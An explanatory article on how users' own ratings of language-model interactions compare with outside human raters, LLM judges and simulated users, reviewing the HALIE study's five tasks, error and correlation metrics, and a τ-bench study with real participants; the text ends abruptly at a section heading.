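# Users' own ratings versus outside and automated scores of human-language model interaction

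## What is being compared when users, outside raters and software score an interaction?

Researchers who evaluate human-language model interaction study how well a person and a language model do together, in a conversation or on a shared task. In a static benchmark, by contrast, researchers give a model fixed inputs and score its outputs, and no user takes part. When a user does take part, the score can come from the user, from people who only read the record, or from software. These scores can disagree, which now matters in practice because some benchmarks publish satisfaction scores for models that no user has rated.

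In an invented example, a traveller asks an airline's chat assistant to move her flight from Friday to Saturday morning. The assistant asks twice for the booking code she gave in her first message, then finds a seat and confirms the change. She rates the conversation 2 out of 5 because she had to type the same six characters three times while standing in a queue with a small child. Someone who later reads the transcript gives it a 4 because the assistant was polite, said nothing false and put her on the right flight. A script checks the booking, finds the right name on the right flight and records a pass.

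None of the three scores is wrong, because the traveller rated an experience, the reader rated a text, and the script checked one row in a database.

### The kinds of score

A first-person rating is a judgement of an interaction by someone who took part in it, like the traveller's 2. Such ratings often concern user satisfaction, which is how content the participant reports being with the interaction or its result, but participants can also rate fluency, ease or helpfulness. A third-party rating comes from a person who did not take part and who sees only the output or the record. Software computes an automated score without a human rater. The script's pass is an automated score of task success, which is whether the intended result came about, regardless of how anyone felt about it.

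An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs or conversations. Its verdicts are automated scores, even though the prompts are often about the user. For example, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested a generic judge prompted to predict the user's satisfaction, from 1 to 5, based on the task, the conversation so far and the latest response. The judge's score is a forecast of the user's own rating, and its accuracy can only be checked against that rating.

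Human onlookers also predict what users would think. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators recruited online read pairs of dialogues and chose the system that "the user would find more satisfying". Two LLM judges did the same task. Annotators and judges agreed in 59.0% of ratings on average, more often than the annotators agreed with each other (47.4%). These figures measure agreement among onlookers, who could agree perfectly even if the users themselves thought otherwise.

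A user simulator is a language model that plays the user and sometimes also rates the interaction afterwards. Its rating is an automated score because software produces it. Although the simulator takes part in the interaction, it has no real need for help, and whether its rating resembles what a person would have reported has to be tested. Wang and colleagues caution that simulated feedback may not match the feedback of the people who held the original conversations.

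The rating gap is the difference between first-person ratings and either of the other kinds, and it can be a difference in level or in ranking. The two come apart. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) offers a small illustration from a comparison of an LLM judge with human annotators, who scored work that participants had produced with models from two families. The judge's average was 0.33 points above the annotators' for the GPT family and 0.15 points above it for the Claude family. Had the judge been equally generous to both, the distance between the families would have been the same on either set of scores. Uneven generosity changes that distance, and between two close competitors it can change the winner. (In this case the difference of 0.18 points fell short of statistical significance, at p = 0.07.)

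### HALIE and its eight cells

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, sets out a framework for sorting scores of these interactions, called Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation (HALIE). The paper applies it to social dialogue, question answering, crosswords, summarization and metaphor writing, using four models from the GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 families. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models called those models outdated in a 2023 post, but the framework does not depend on them.

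It starts from the observation that users interact with a system rather than a bare model. The system consists of a model, an interface and system logic that connects the two. Its state at any moment is mostly the text on the screen, plus any hidden information that later steps depend on. The user takes an action, such as typing a character or clicking "send". If the action requires the model, the system logic builds a prompt from the current state, sends it to the model and displays the completion, which produces a new state. If the user has only typed a character, the system updates the text box and waits. This repeats until an action ends the session. The interaction trace is the resulting sequence of state-action pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where a is the action the user took in state s.

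Filling in a survey also counts as an action in this scheme, so the trace can include the user's own rating. A researcher who wants an independent outside judgement has to remove that rating before passing the trace on.

The formalism shows what a given rater can and cannot see. In HALIE's crossword task, the screen displayed the whole chat history, but the system sent only the latest message to the model. Someone who read the chat without knowing this might mark the model down for forgetfulness, when the system logic had withheld the earlier messages. In the summarization task, the prompt contained all the documents and corrected summaries from earlier in the session, but the user could not see that history. HALIE's traces also record keystrokes, cursor movements and times, which an ordinary transcript lacks, but no trace would have recorded the traveller's queue.

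Scores of a trace vary along three dimensions. The target is what is scored, either the output alone or the whole process that led to it. The perspective is first-person or third-party. The criterion is either quality, which covers relatively objective matters such as accuracy and fluency, or preference, which covers attitudes such as enjoyment. Third parties can have preferences too. Lee and colleagues point out that a reader may dislike a certain kind of story and still think it is a good one.

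Two options on each of three dimensions give eight cells. HALIE's five tasks supply an example for each:

| Target | Perspective | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | First-person | Preference | Enjoyment of the crossword session |
| Process | First-person | Quality | Helpfulness of the model during a quiz |
| Process | Third-party | Preference | Number of queries in a crossword session |
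| Process | Third-party | Quality | Number of queries per quiz question |
| Output | First-person | Preference | Satisfaction with one's own metaphors |
| Output | First-person | Quality | Consistency of a summary with its document, rated by the user who edits it |
| Output | Third-party | Preference | Interestingness of a metaphor |
| Output | Third-party | Quality | Accuracy of the quiz answers |

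Static evaluation fills only the bottom of the table's eight rows. Collaboration quality, meaning how well the person and system worked together, belongs in the upper half. A score of the finished product cannot establish it, because the product can be good even when the collaboration was miserable and the user did most of the work.

Lee and colleagues interpreted the number of queries differently in two tasks. In the crossword task, they took it as a sign of engagement, reasoning that people who like the assistant will consult it more. In the quiz, they took it as a sign of effort, so fewer queries were better. Both interpretations are sensible, and the count alone gives no reason to prefer either. This is a problem of validity, or whether a score measures what it is said to measure.

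Some of the sorting is also debatable, so the categories work better as questions to ask about a metric than as strict classes. The paper lists edit distance, the amount of text a user changed in a model's summary, as a third-party metric in its tables, but introduces it as a first-person measure when discussing the summarization task. Both labels are understandable, since software computes the number from the user's edits. Ease of interaction is listed as a preference in one table and as a quality in another.

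HALIE's third-party perspective covers both human outsiders and automatic metrics. The two are worth separating because two readers of the traveller's transcript may well rate it differently, while a database check returns the same answer every time. Lee and colleagues also limit the framework to a single human user interacting with a model. They say it may not apply when one language model evaluates another, and they exclude people who only read and rate outputs without influencing them. An LLM judge still fits fairly easily in the table's third-party rows. A user simulator fits nowhere in the table, because it acts like a participant but has no first-person experience to report.

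### When a disagreement is about perspective

The traveller's 2 and the script's pass differ in target, perspective and criterion all at once, so they don't establish that users see things differently from outsiders, though users may. If asked, the traveller might have agreed that she was on the right flight, and the reader might have agreed that three requests for one code are irritating.

Eight cells make 28 possible pairs, and only four of those pairs differ in perspective alone. Twelve pairs differ in two dimensions and four differ in all three, so a researcher who compares whatever scores are available will seldom isolate perspective.

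Choosing the right pair of cells to compare is not enough, because one cell can hold several questions. Fluency and helpfulness can both be first-person judgements of quality, yet a model can score high on one and low on the other. In HALIE's summarization task, users found TextDavinci the most helpful model, while outside raters found TextBabbage the most consistent. Users also rated TextBabbage the most consistent, so the different winners reflect different questions rather than a disagreement between users and raters.

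The scale and the unit also need to match. HALIE reports users' ratings of relevance on a scale that runs to 1 and outsiders' ratings on a scale that runs to 5, so one can compare how the two groups rank the models but not how generous they are. Similarly, a rating of a single turn is different from a rating of a whole session. A scale can also measure more than its label suggests. In the data of Wang and colleagues, participants rated their satisfaction with each turn, and the instructions described a 4 as satisfied and helpful but still improvable, which combines a preference and a judgement of quality in one number.

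Even when all of this matches, the participant and the outside rater may know different things, sometimes by design. The outside raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did not know which model a participant had used or how the study had presented that model to the participant. This blinding protects the raters from bias, but it means that they and the participants had different information. Some disagreement is also noise. Reliability is the share of variation in ratings that reflects the thing rated rather than the rater or chance. Where it is low, even two participants with the same experience would disagree.

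### Measuring the disagreement

Mean absolute error is the average distance between two sets of scores. If users gave the ratings y₁ to y_N and a judge gave ŷ₁ to ŷ_N, then

MAE = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |y_N − ŷ_N|) / N.

An error of 0 means that the judge matched every rating. On a five-point scale, an error below 1 sounds respectable.

It need not be. Suppose that users rate five conversations 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and that Judge A answers 5 every time. The errors are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, and their mean is 0.8. Yet Judge A cannot tell the bad conversation from the good ones, and would have given the same answers without reading any of them. Two more invented judges help to show what the average conceals:

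| | Conversations 1 to 4 | Conversation 5 | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 each | 1 | | | |
| Judge A | 5 each | 5 | +0.8 | 0.8 | undefined |
| Judge B | 4 each | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Judge C | 4 each | 5 | 0 | 1.6 | −1 |

Judge B scores slightly low and always identifies the bad conversation. Its mean absolute error equals Judge A's. Judge C ranks the conversations in reverse order, yet its signed error is zero because four small underestimates cancel one large overestimate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) therefore reports both signed and absolute errors in its comparison of 120 judge designs.

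Rank correlation separates the three judges. It measures whether two sets of scores put things in the same order, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks. Kendall's version counts how often the two sets agree on which item in each pair is better, and a variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Five conversations make ten pairs, but the users' ratings tie in six of them, so a judge can agree or disagree with the users' ordering only on the four pairs that include the bad conversation. Judge B gets all four right and Judge C gets all four wrong. Judge A gives every conversation the same score, so the formula divides by zero and yields no value.

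Rank correlation also has a limitation, because it ignores how high or low the ratings are. A judge who answered 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 would get a perfect correlation while rating four delighted users as unhappy. It makes sense to report both kinds of measure, as *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) does, using mean absolute error for individual labels and Kendall's measure for how the labels rank competing recommender systems.

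The meaning of a correlation also depends on what each data point represents. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction. But each data point is an average over one type of purpose, such as asking for advice, and the 420 participants rated their satisfaction with language model services for each purpose. The benchmark therefore tracks which purposes these services serve well, but it could do so while hardly distinguishing one user's good conversation from another's bad one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses a stricter method. It computes correlations among answers to the same query before averaging, so that a judge's result does not improve just because its scores reflect differences in difficulty between queries.

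Judge A always predicts the most common rating in the data, a rule called the most-common-rating baseline. When more than half of all ratings share one value, no other constant prediction has a lower mean absolute error. The rule uses no information about any particular conversation, so a judge must beat it to show that its scores depend on what happened in the conversation.

The baseline is hard to beat on real data because users' ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants gave 8,060 assistant turns a mean rating of 4.23, and rated 6,799 of them 4 or 5. A baseline that labeled every turn satisfactory would be right 84% of the time but would miss all 1,261 turns rated below 4.

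In practice, a language model judge can predict satisfaction ratings less accurately than a constant does. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), always predicting the average rating gave a root-mean-square error of 0.82. (This measure penalises large errors more heavily than mean absolute error does, and it makes the mean a harder constant to beat than the most common rating.) A language model that answered the satisfaction question directly did worse. After calibration to each human judge, it barely beat the constant, and its correlation with the human judges was about 0.2. The full LLM-Rubric method, which also asks the model finer-grained questions, had roughly half the constant's error.

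*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, found that its LLM judges behaved much like Judge A, giving nearly constant scores near the top of the scale. Human annotators' ratings varied about seven times as much relative to the mean, and the judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human ratings.

A direct remedy is to score the detection of bad conversations separately. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) did this with an F-score for dissatisfied cases, because most turns and dialogues are satisfactory. The F-score combines the share of flagged cases that really are bad with the share of bad cases that get flagged. Judge A flags nothing, so it scores zero. The score also depends on which ratings count as dissatisfied. The 2020 paper counts a rating of 3 as satisfactory,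 while Wang and colleagues count it as dissatisfied, so their F-scores are not comparable even though both use a five-point scale.

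## What did the HALIE study of five interactive tasks find?

Lee and colleagues applied their framework to 1,015 interaction traces they collected from crowd workers using four language models. The abstract of an early version of the paper says that first-person and third-party metrics can diverge. In most of the study's divergences, however, the users and the outsiders answered different questions. In the one task where both groups rated the same qualities, they largely agreed.

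The study used four models that were current in 2022, so its results are weak evidence about today's assistants. OpenAI made TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci, and AI21 Labs made Jumbo. TextDavinci and the smaller TextBabbage were instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training on human-written demonstrations and highly rated outputs. Lee and colleagues suspect that later models, tuned for chat, have partly closed the gap between static and interactive performance.

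The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them about $18 an hour or more. To qualify, each worker needed more than 10,000 approved tasks.

| Task | Participants | What they did | Source of third-party scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | 189 | Chatted about an everyday situation | None |
| Question answering | 342 | Took a multiple-choice quiz, half of it with a model's help | Software |
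| Crosswords | 350 | Worked on a puzzle for 30 minutes with a chat assistant | Software |
| Summarization | 39 | Corrected a model's summaries of news articles | Software and 18 outside raters |
| Metaphor writing | 32 | Wrote metaphorical sentences with a model's suggestions | Software and 7 outside raters |

Only two tasks had human outside raters, and those were the two with the fewest participants.

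In the quiz and the crosswords, each participant used a single model, so ratings of different models came from different people. The reason was practical, since a summarization worker who tried all four models would have needed two hours instead of 30 minutes. The paper calls a difference between models significant if it reaches the 0.05 level in the Tukey-Kramer test, which compares every pair of models and corrects for the number of pairs.

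### Summarization

In each summarization session, a worker went through ten news articles. For each article, the model wrote a one-sentence summary. The worker rated it for consistency, relevance and coherence, edited it, and rated the edited version. The edited version stayed in the prompt so that the model could learn from it. After the tenth article, the worker rated how helpful the assistant had been, how much editing its summaries had needed and whether it had improved.

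The 39 workers completed 80 sessions, 20 with each model. The researchers built the sessions from a pool of 964 articles drawn from the XSum dataset. They then sampled 100 of the articles that workers had seen, and 18 other workers rated the models' original summaries of them. Three raters assessed each summary.

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rated by users (out of 5) | 4.20 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 3.30 |
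| Editing needed, rated by users (out of 5) | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Edit distance (words) | 12.38 | 16.34 | 14.19 | 15.12 |
| Length before editing (words) | 17.70 | 20.11 | 16.96 | 14.75 |
| Length after editing (words) | 25.08 | 32.61 | 25.05 | 25.33 |

Users found TextDavinci the most helpful and edited its summaries the least. Outside raters, however, judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, against 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage's lead in consistency over each of the other models was statistically significant, as was the difference in edit distance between TextBabbage and TextDavinci. The difference in helpfulness between those two models was not significant, although 0.8 points on a five-point scale looks large. With 20 sessions per model, the only significant difference in helpfulness was TextDavinci's lead over Jumbo.

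The introduction to the early version of the paper makes the stronger claim that the model third parties rate best might be the worst from the first-person perspective. TextBabbage's summaries did need the most editing, but its users rated it slightly more helpful than Jumbo's users rated Jumbo, so it came last on editing and third on helpfulness.

TextBabbage's advantage in consistency probably comes from copying. Lee and colleagues measured copying with a score called density, which takes the length of the copied passage containing each word in a summary and averages it over all the words. TextBabbage scored 16.11, while the other models scored between 4.09 and 4.86. Since TextBabbage's summaries averaged about 20 words, many of them were probably mostly a sentence copied from the article.

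A copied sentence is nearly always consistent with its source, but it can still be a poor summary. If an article describes the weather on the morning of a trial before reporting the verdict, copying its first sentence gives an accurate but useless summary. The edits fit this account. Users lengthened TextBabbage's summaries by 12.5 words on average, compared with 7.4 for TextDavinci's. Most of the edit distance for TextBabbage was therefore added text, which suggests that users spent more effort filling gaps than correcting errors.

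As a session went on, users edited TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more, which led Lee and colleagues to suggest that TextDavinci learned better from the corrections. The outside raters could not have seen this trend because they judged summaries one at a time. Users rated TextDavinci highest for improvement, but gave it only 2.60 out of 5, and the differences between models were not significant.

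The paper labels edit distance inconsistently, which affects how to interpret the result. If edit distance is a first-person measure, it adds to the evidence that users and outsiders disagree. If it is a third-party measure, then TextDavinci does better on one third-party measure and TextBabbage on another, and the split is no longer between users and outsiders. Users and software agreed when they measured the same thing, since users' impressions of how much editing the summaries needed put the four models in the same order as the edit distances.

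### Users and outsiders on the same qualities

Users rated whole sessions for helpfulness, while outside raters scored single summaries for consistency. Users also rated single summaries on the same three qualities as the outside raters, but those ratings are reported in the appendix rather than in the main results.

| Quality | Raters | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
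| Consistency | Users | 56% | 75% | 57% | 50% |
| Consistency | Outsiders | 65% | 89% | 57% | 56% |
| Relevance | Users (out of 1) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | Outsiders (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.15 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Coherence | Users (out of 1) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | Outsiders (out of 5) | 4.70 | 4.51 | 4.53 | 4.60 |

Users and outsiders both rated TextBabbage the most consistent model by a wide margin. They agreed on which model was more consistent in five of the six possible pairs. The exception was TextDavinci and Davinci, which users rated one percentage point apart. The two groups differed more in the scores they gave than in how they ranked the models, since outsiders were more lenient with three of the four models, by 6 to 14 points.

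The other two qualities show a similar pattern. Both groups put TextBabbage first for relevance and last for coherence. This adds little, however, because users' relevance ratings ranged only from 0.61 to 0.67, with standard errors of about 0.05, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The appendix does not say whether the users' figures describe the original summaries or the edited ones, which complicates the comparison. They probably describe the originals. Users had to make the edited versions consistent and rated summaries higher after editing, so it would be strange if they had judged only half of Jumbo's edited summaries consistent.

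The appendix also appears to swap the outsiders' relevance and coherence figures. The table above follows the main results, where the text matches the numbers. If the appendix's labels were correct, outsiders would have ranked TextDavinci first and TextBabbage last for relevance, and the two groups would disagree. The consistency figures are the same in both places.

TextBabbage's users, then, noticed that its summaries were faithful to the articles, and they still rated its help lower than TextDavinci's users rated theirs.

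### Crosswords

In the crossword task, each participant worked on one of five puzzles and could use a chat window to talk to an "AI Teammate". The table shows users' ratings and the share of correct letters in their puzzles, along with the equivalent figures from the quiz.

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword: fluency (out of 5) | 3.65 | 3.14 | 2.26 | 2.30 |
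| Crossword: helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Crossword: correct letters | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Quiz: fluency (out of 5) | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Quiz: helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Quiz: correct answers with the model | 69% | 52% | 48% | 54% |

TextDavinci ranked first for both helpfulness and correct letters. TextBabbage ranked second for helpfulness but last for correct letters, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that users' impressions can differ from their results. The rankings do not establish this, because in the main analysis the three weaker models do not differ significantly in helpfulness, and the only significant difference in correct letters is between TextDavinci and TextBabbage. A regression in the appendix does find TextBabbage more helpful than Davinci, but it does not cover accuracy, so it supports only the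 difference in helpfulness.

On each of the five puzzles, users found TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models. Yet its users got significantly more letters correct on only one puzzle, SIT, and did significantly worse on another, NYT-1.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models gave fluent, confident, but wrong answers that users mistook for help. They also found that the models did best on clues about facts and struggled with wordplay, so how useful an assistant was could depend on the mix of clues in a puzzle. Stanford CRFM (2023) later reexamined the traces with related questions, including whether users notice false information and whether a confident tone makes them easier to mislead. Crossword solvers have some protection because a wrong word often conflicts with the words that cross it.

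NYT-1 is the study's best evidence that people can rate an assistant highly while getting a worse result, but the evidence is thin. If the researchers spread the 350 workers evenly over four models and five puzzles, each combination had 17 or 18 people, so a few weak solvers could noticeably lower a group's average. TextDavinci's users did worse on this puzzle than other assisted users, but nobody solved the puzzles without an assistant, so the study can't show that they would have done better alone.

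The paper also says that perceived helpfulness exceeded the improvement in accuracy. This is hard to test, because points on a five-point scale can't be converted into percentages of correct letters. TextDavinci's 3.14 is only a moderate rating, close to the middle of the scale. Users may also have valued things other than correct letters. Some enjoyed working out how to get useful answers from the assistant, and one Davinci user thought the puzzle might be less fun if the assistant supplied every answer.

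### Question answering

The quiz had a pool of 30 multiple-choice questions, six from each of five subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Each participant answered ten of them, five with a model's help and five without, and could query the model as often as they liked. Participants could not use a search engine.

Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful here, and they also gave the most correct answers and needed the fewest queries with it. Below first place, the rankings for helpfulness and accuracy differ, with Jumbo second for accuracy but last for helpfulness. However, the accuracy order of the other three models is uncertain, because their scores lie within 6 points of each other and each has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

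In both the quiz and the crosswords, the models rank in the same order by helpfulness as by fluency, but in a different order by accuracy. Fluent text may make an assistant seem helpful. Alternatively, because the same people answered both questions in one survey, those who liked an assistant may have rated it higher on everything. Four models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

In the appendix, Lee and colleagues report that TextDavinci's group answered 54% of quiz questions correctly without a model, compared with 46% for Davinci's group, and they warn of possible bias in who ended up in which group. If TextDavinci's group happened to include better quiz-takers, some of its lead would be due to the participants rather than the model.

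However, the difference may come from how the researchers calculated these figures. For every model, the figure with assistance is exactly 8 points higher than the figure without it. A regression that assumed all four models helped equally would produce this pattern, and it would also attribute some of TextDavinci's advantage to the people who used it.

The paper's other averages suggest that the four groups were about equally good at the quiz without help. TextDavinci's users made 0.83 queries per question over the whole quiz and 1.78 per question when they used the model, so they used it on about 47% of the questions. They answered 58% of all questions correctly and 69% of those on which they used the model, which implies that they got about 48% of the rest right. The same calculation gives about 50% for each of the other three groups. These estimates could be off by a few points because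 they use rounded averages.

It also suggests that only TextDavinci helped much. Users of the other three models scored at most about 3 points higher with the model than without it, and Davinci's users scored slightly lower. Yet all three groups rated their model's helpfulness above the middle of the scale. Users may have turned to the model on harder questions, which would hide some of its benefit. But they queried it on 86% of the questions where they could, so they had little room to be selective.

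To compare the quiz with a static test, the researchers also gave each model the questions word for word, with no examples (zero-shot) and no user. In nutrition, TextBabbage had the lowest zero-shot accuracy, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best assisted accuracy. In US foreign policy, Davinci had the best zero-shot accuracy and Jumbo the worst, yet Jumbo's users scored higher than Davinci's. TextDavinci and Davinci both scored higher alone than with a user in that subject.

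Such reversals can happen because users choose what to type. The instructions for participants included an example about the camelopard, an old name for the giraffe. When someone asked directly for another name for the camelopard, the model replied that it was a cross between a camel and a leopard. When someone typed the four possible answers followed by "Another name for camelopard is", the model completed the sentence with "giraffe". A static test with fixed wording records only one of these results. Users of Davinci and Jumbo were more likely to learn to write unfinished sentences instead of questions, because these models responded poorly to questions.

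Still, each subject had only six questions, so each question was worth about 17 percentage points of zero-shot accuracy, and one lucky answer could change a model's rank. The reversals are also between two kinds of accuracy, both scored by software, so they are evidence about interaction but not about whether users' judgments differ from outsiders'.

### Metaphor writing

Participants in this task had ten minutes to write as many sentences as they could to express a given metaphor. If the metaphor was "Time is money", they could write "That flat tire cost me an hour." The system offered five suggestions whenever a participant asked for them. The seven outside raters then judged whether the sentences were apt, specific and easy to picture, with two raters for each sentence.

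| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' satisfaction with their sentences (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.14 | 4.33 | 4.40 |
| Users' willingness to reuse the system (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Overall quality, rated by outsiders | 78% | 78% | 88% | 84% |
| Suggestions that users accepted | 51% | 56% | 71% | 68% |

TextDavinci's users were the most satisfied with their sentences, yet outside raters gave those sentences the lowest overall rating, tied with TextBabbage's. Lee and colleagues conclude that a more satisfying experience may not go with better output, and add that the small numbers of users and raters make strong conclusions difficult. None of the differences between models is significant in either the users' or the outside raters' ratings, and the highest and lowest satisfaction scores are only 0.28 points apart.

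The comparison also depends heavily on which of the users' ratings one picks. The paper reports correlations of 0.95 between helpfulness and satisfaction and 0.74 between ease and willingness to reuse the system. Correlating the four models' averages gives the same figures, so each rests on four data points. The same calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.29 between users' satisfaction and outsiders' ratings of quality, but 0.95 between users' willingness to reuse the system and those outside ratings. Four averages are too few to establish how closely users and outsiders agree.

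Participants rated how satisfied they were with all the sentences they had come up with, while the raters assessed one sentence at a time. So someone who wrote a dozen serviceable sentences in ten minutes could reasonably be more satisfied than someone who wrote three good ones.

The share of suggestions that users accepted differs significantly between models and is much higher for Davinci than for TextDavinci. This measure is based on users' behaviour, and Davinci also scores higher in the outsiders' ratings.

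### Social dialogue

Participants gave all the scores in the dialogue task, so the task cannot show whether users and outsiders disagree, but it does show that one group of users can favour different models on different questions. Users rated TextDavinci best for fluency, making sense and humanness, which covered empathy and common sense. They rated Davinci best for replies specific to what the user had said, judging 92% of its replies specific, against 83% for TextDavinci. For both models, users were inclined to continue the conversation after 91% of replies.

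Lee and colleagues suggest that Davinci's specificity made up for its weaknesses and that this deserves further study. Users' average willingness to talk to the chatbot again was higher for TextDavinci (4.09 out of 5) than for Davinci (3.80), but the difference was not significant.

These first-person ratings were slightly artificial, because participants had to talk as though an assigned situation, such as losing their keys, had happened to them. Someone who has really lost their keys might care less about whether a chatbot is interesting.

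### Which findings stand

The firmest result comes from the summarization task, where different criteria favoured different models. TextBabbage had a large and significant lead in consistency, which users' own ratings confirm, but TextDavinci's summaries needed significantly less editing. There is much less support for the claim that users and outsiders judge the same summaries differently. The like-for-like ratings suggest that they judge them similarly, although it is unclear which summaries the users' ratings describe.

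TextDavinci's popularity in the crossword and quiz tasks and its better accuracy in the quiz are also well supported. The NYT-1 result, the zero-shot reversals and the contrast in metaphor writing are suggestive, and each would be worth testing again with more people, more questions or both.

Even the significant results from summarization may be less certain than they look. The 39 workers could take part repeatedly, and sessions by the same worker are not independent, since someone who rates generously once is likely to do so again. The paper's tests comparing models don't account for this. Some of the paper's tables are also inconsistent. Besides the swapped columns, users' enjoyment of TextDavinci in the crossword task is 2.91 out of 5 in the main results but 3.42 in the appendix.

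The participants were also crowd workers. Lee and colleagues caution that such workers have different incentives and that the findings may not carry over to people who use these systems for their own purposes. In the summarization task, workers earned $10 for a session of about 30 minutes, so a model whose summaries needed less editing raised their hourly pay. Someone who needed an accurate summary for her own work might have accepted more editing.

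## What happens when real people replace simulated users in an agent benchmark?

HALIE had real users whose ratings could be compared with outsiders' scores. Many newer benchmarks use a language model to play the user instead, including τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with people. The agent succeeded less often with people than with most simulated customers, and people rated it lower than a simulator did. People's ratings were also only weakly related to whether the benchmark recorded a pass or a fail.

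### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a simulated customer talks to an agent, a language model that can use software tools. The customer, originally played by GPT-4, works from a written instruction that gives their identity, goal and sometimes mood. The agent never sees this instruction. It has a company policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

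When the customer ends the conversation, software computes a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The agent passes only if the final database exactly matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain all the required information.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. To pass, the agent must refund the bottle to the right credit card, make no other change to the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The instruction also says that Davis is in debt and sad, but the reward doesn't depend on how kindly the agent treats her.

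This scheme works only if every instruction allows exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues tested each instruction on a GPT-4 Turbo agent and revised it until they found no ambiguity. They wanted to replace "subjective and noisy human judgments" with a simple comparison of databases. They acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for success, since an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but can still pass. They also examined 40 failed retail conversations and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed.

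τ-bench also measures consistency. If an agent passes a task in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that it would pass k times out of k is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark averages this over tasks. An agent that passes six of eight attempts scores 0.75 for k = 1 but only 15/28, or about 0.54, for k = 2. In the original tests, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its score for eight attempts was below 25%. The attempts differ only because the two models word their messages differently each time, so the measure shows how well the agent copes with one simulator's variations. Real customers may vary more.

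### The study with 451 participants

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Three participants attempted each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Participants read the customer's instruction in a side panel, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

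After each conversation, the participant answered eight multiple-choice questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | No, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained; no, it failed; partially; yes; fully, exceeding expectations |
| How efficient was it? | Very inefficient; somewhat inefficient; about right; very efficient |
| How did the number of clarifying questions feel? | Too few; about right; too many |
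| How much effort did answering them take? | Low; medium; high |
| Does the agent feel human-like? | No; partially; yes |
| How smooth was the interaction during clarification? | Not smooth; OK; smooth; excellent |
| How good was the agent's overall performance? | 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) |
| Would you reuse the agent for similar problems in life? | Absolutely no; no; maybe; yes; absolutely yes |

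Two open questions then asked for examples of what the agent did well or badly and for suggested improvements.

None of the questions is directly about satisfaction. Those on overall performance and willingness to reuse the agent come closest. Human-likeness is a less direct measure, since a customer can be satisfied with an agent that is obviously a machine.

As in HALIE's dialogue task, the participants played assigned roles, so they didn't actually need the help they asked for. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered their ratings. Someone with a real flight to change might be angrier about having to repeat a booking code, or might be relieved enough by the result to forgive it.

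Two other features of the study could have affected the ratings. The chat window showed some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool activity, which some participants said made its replies seem wordy. This may have made the agent feel less human than in an ordinary customer service chat. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those that passed. GPT-5 had to judge whether the participant had played the role well and whether the survey answers reflected "the actual conversation experience". It could therefore reject a participant's ratings because they did not seem to fit the record. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject ratings that looked odd from outside, the remaining ratings would overstate how closely participants agree with outside judgements.

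### The User-Sim Index

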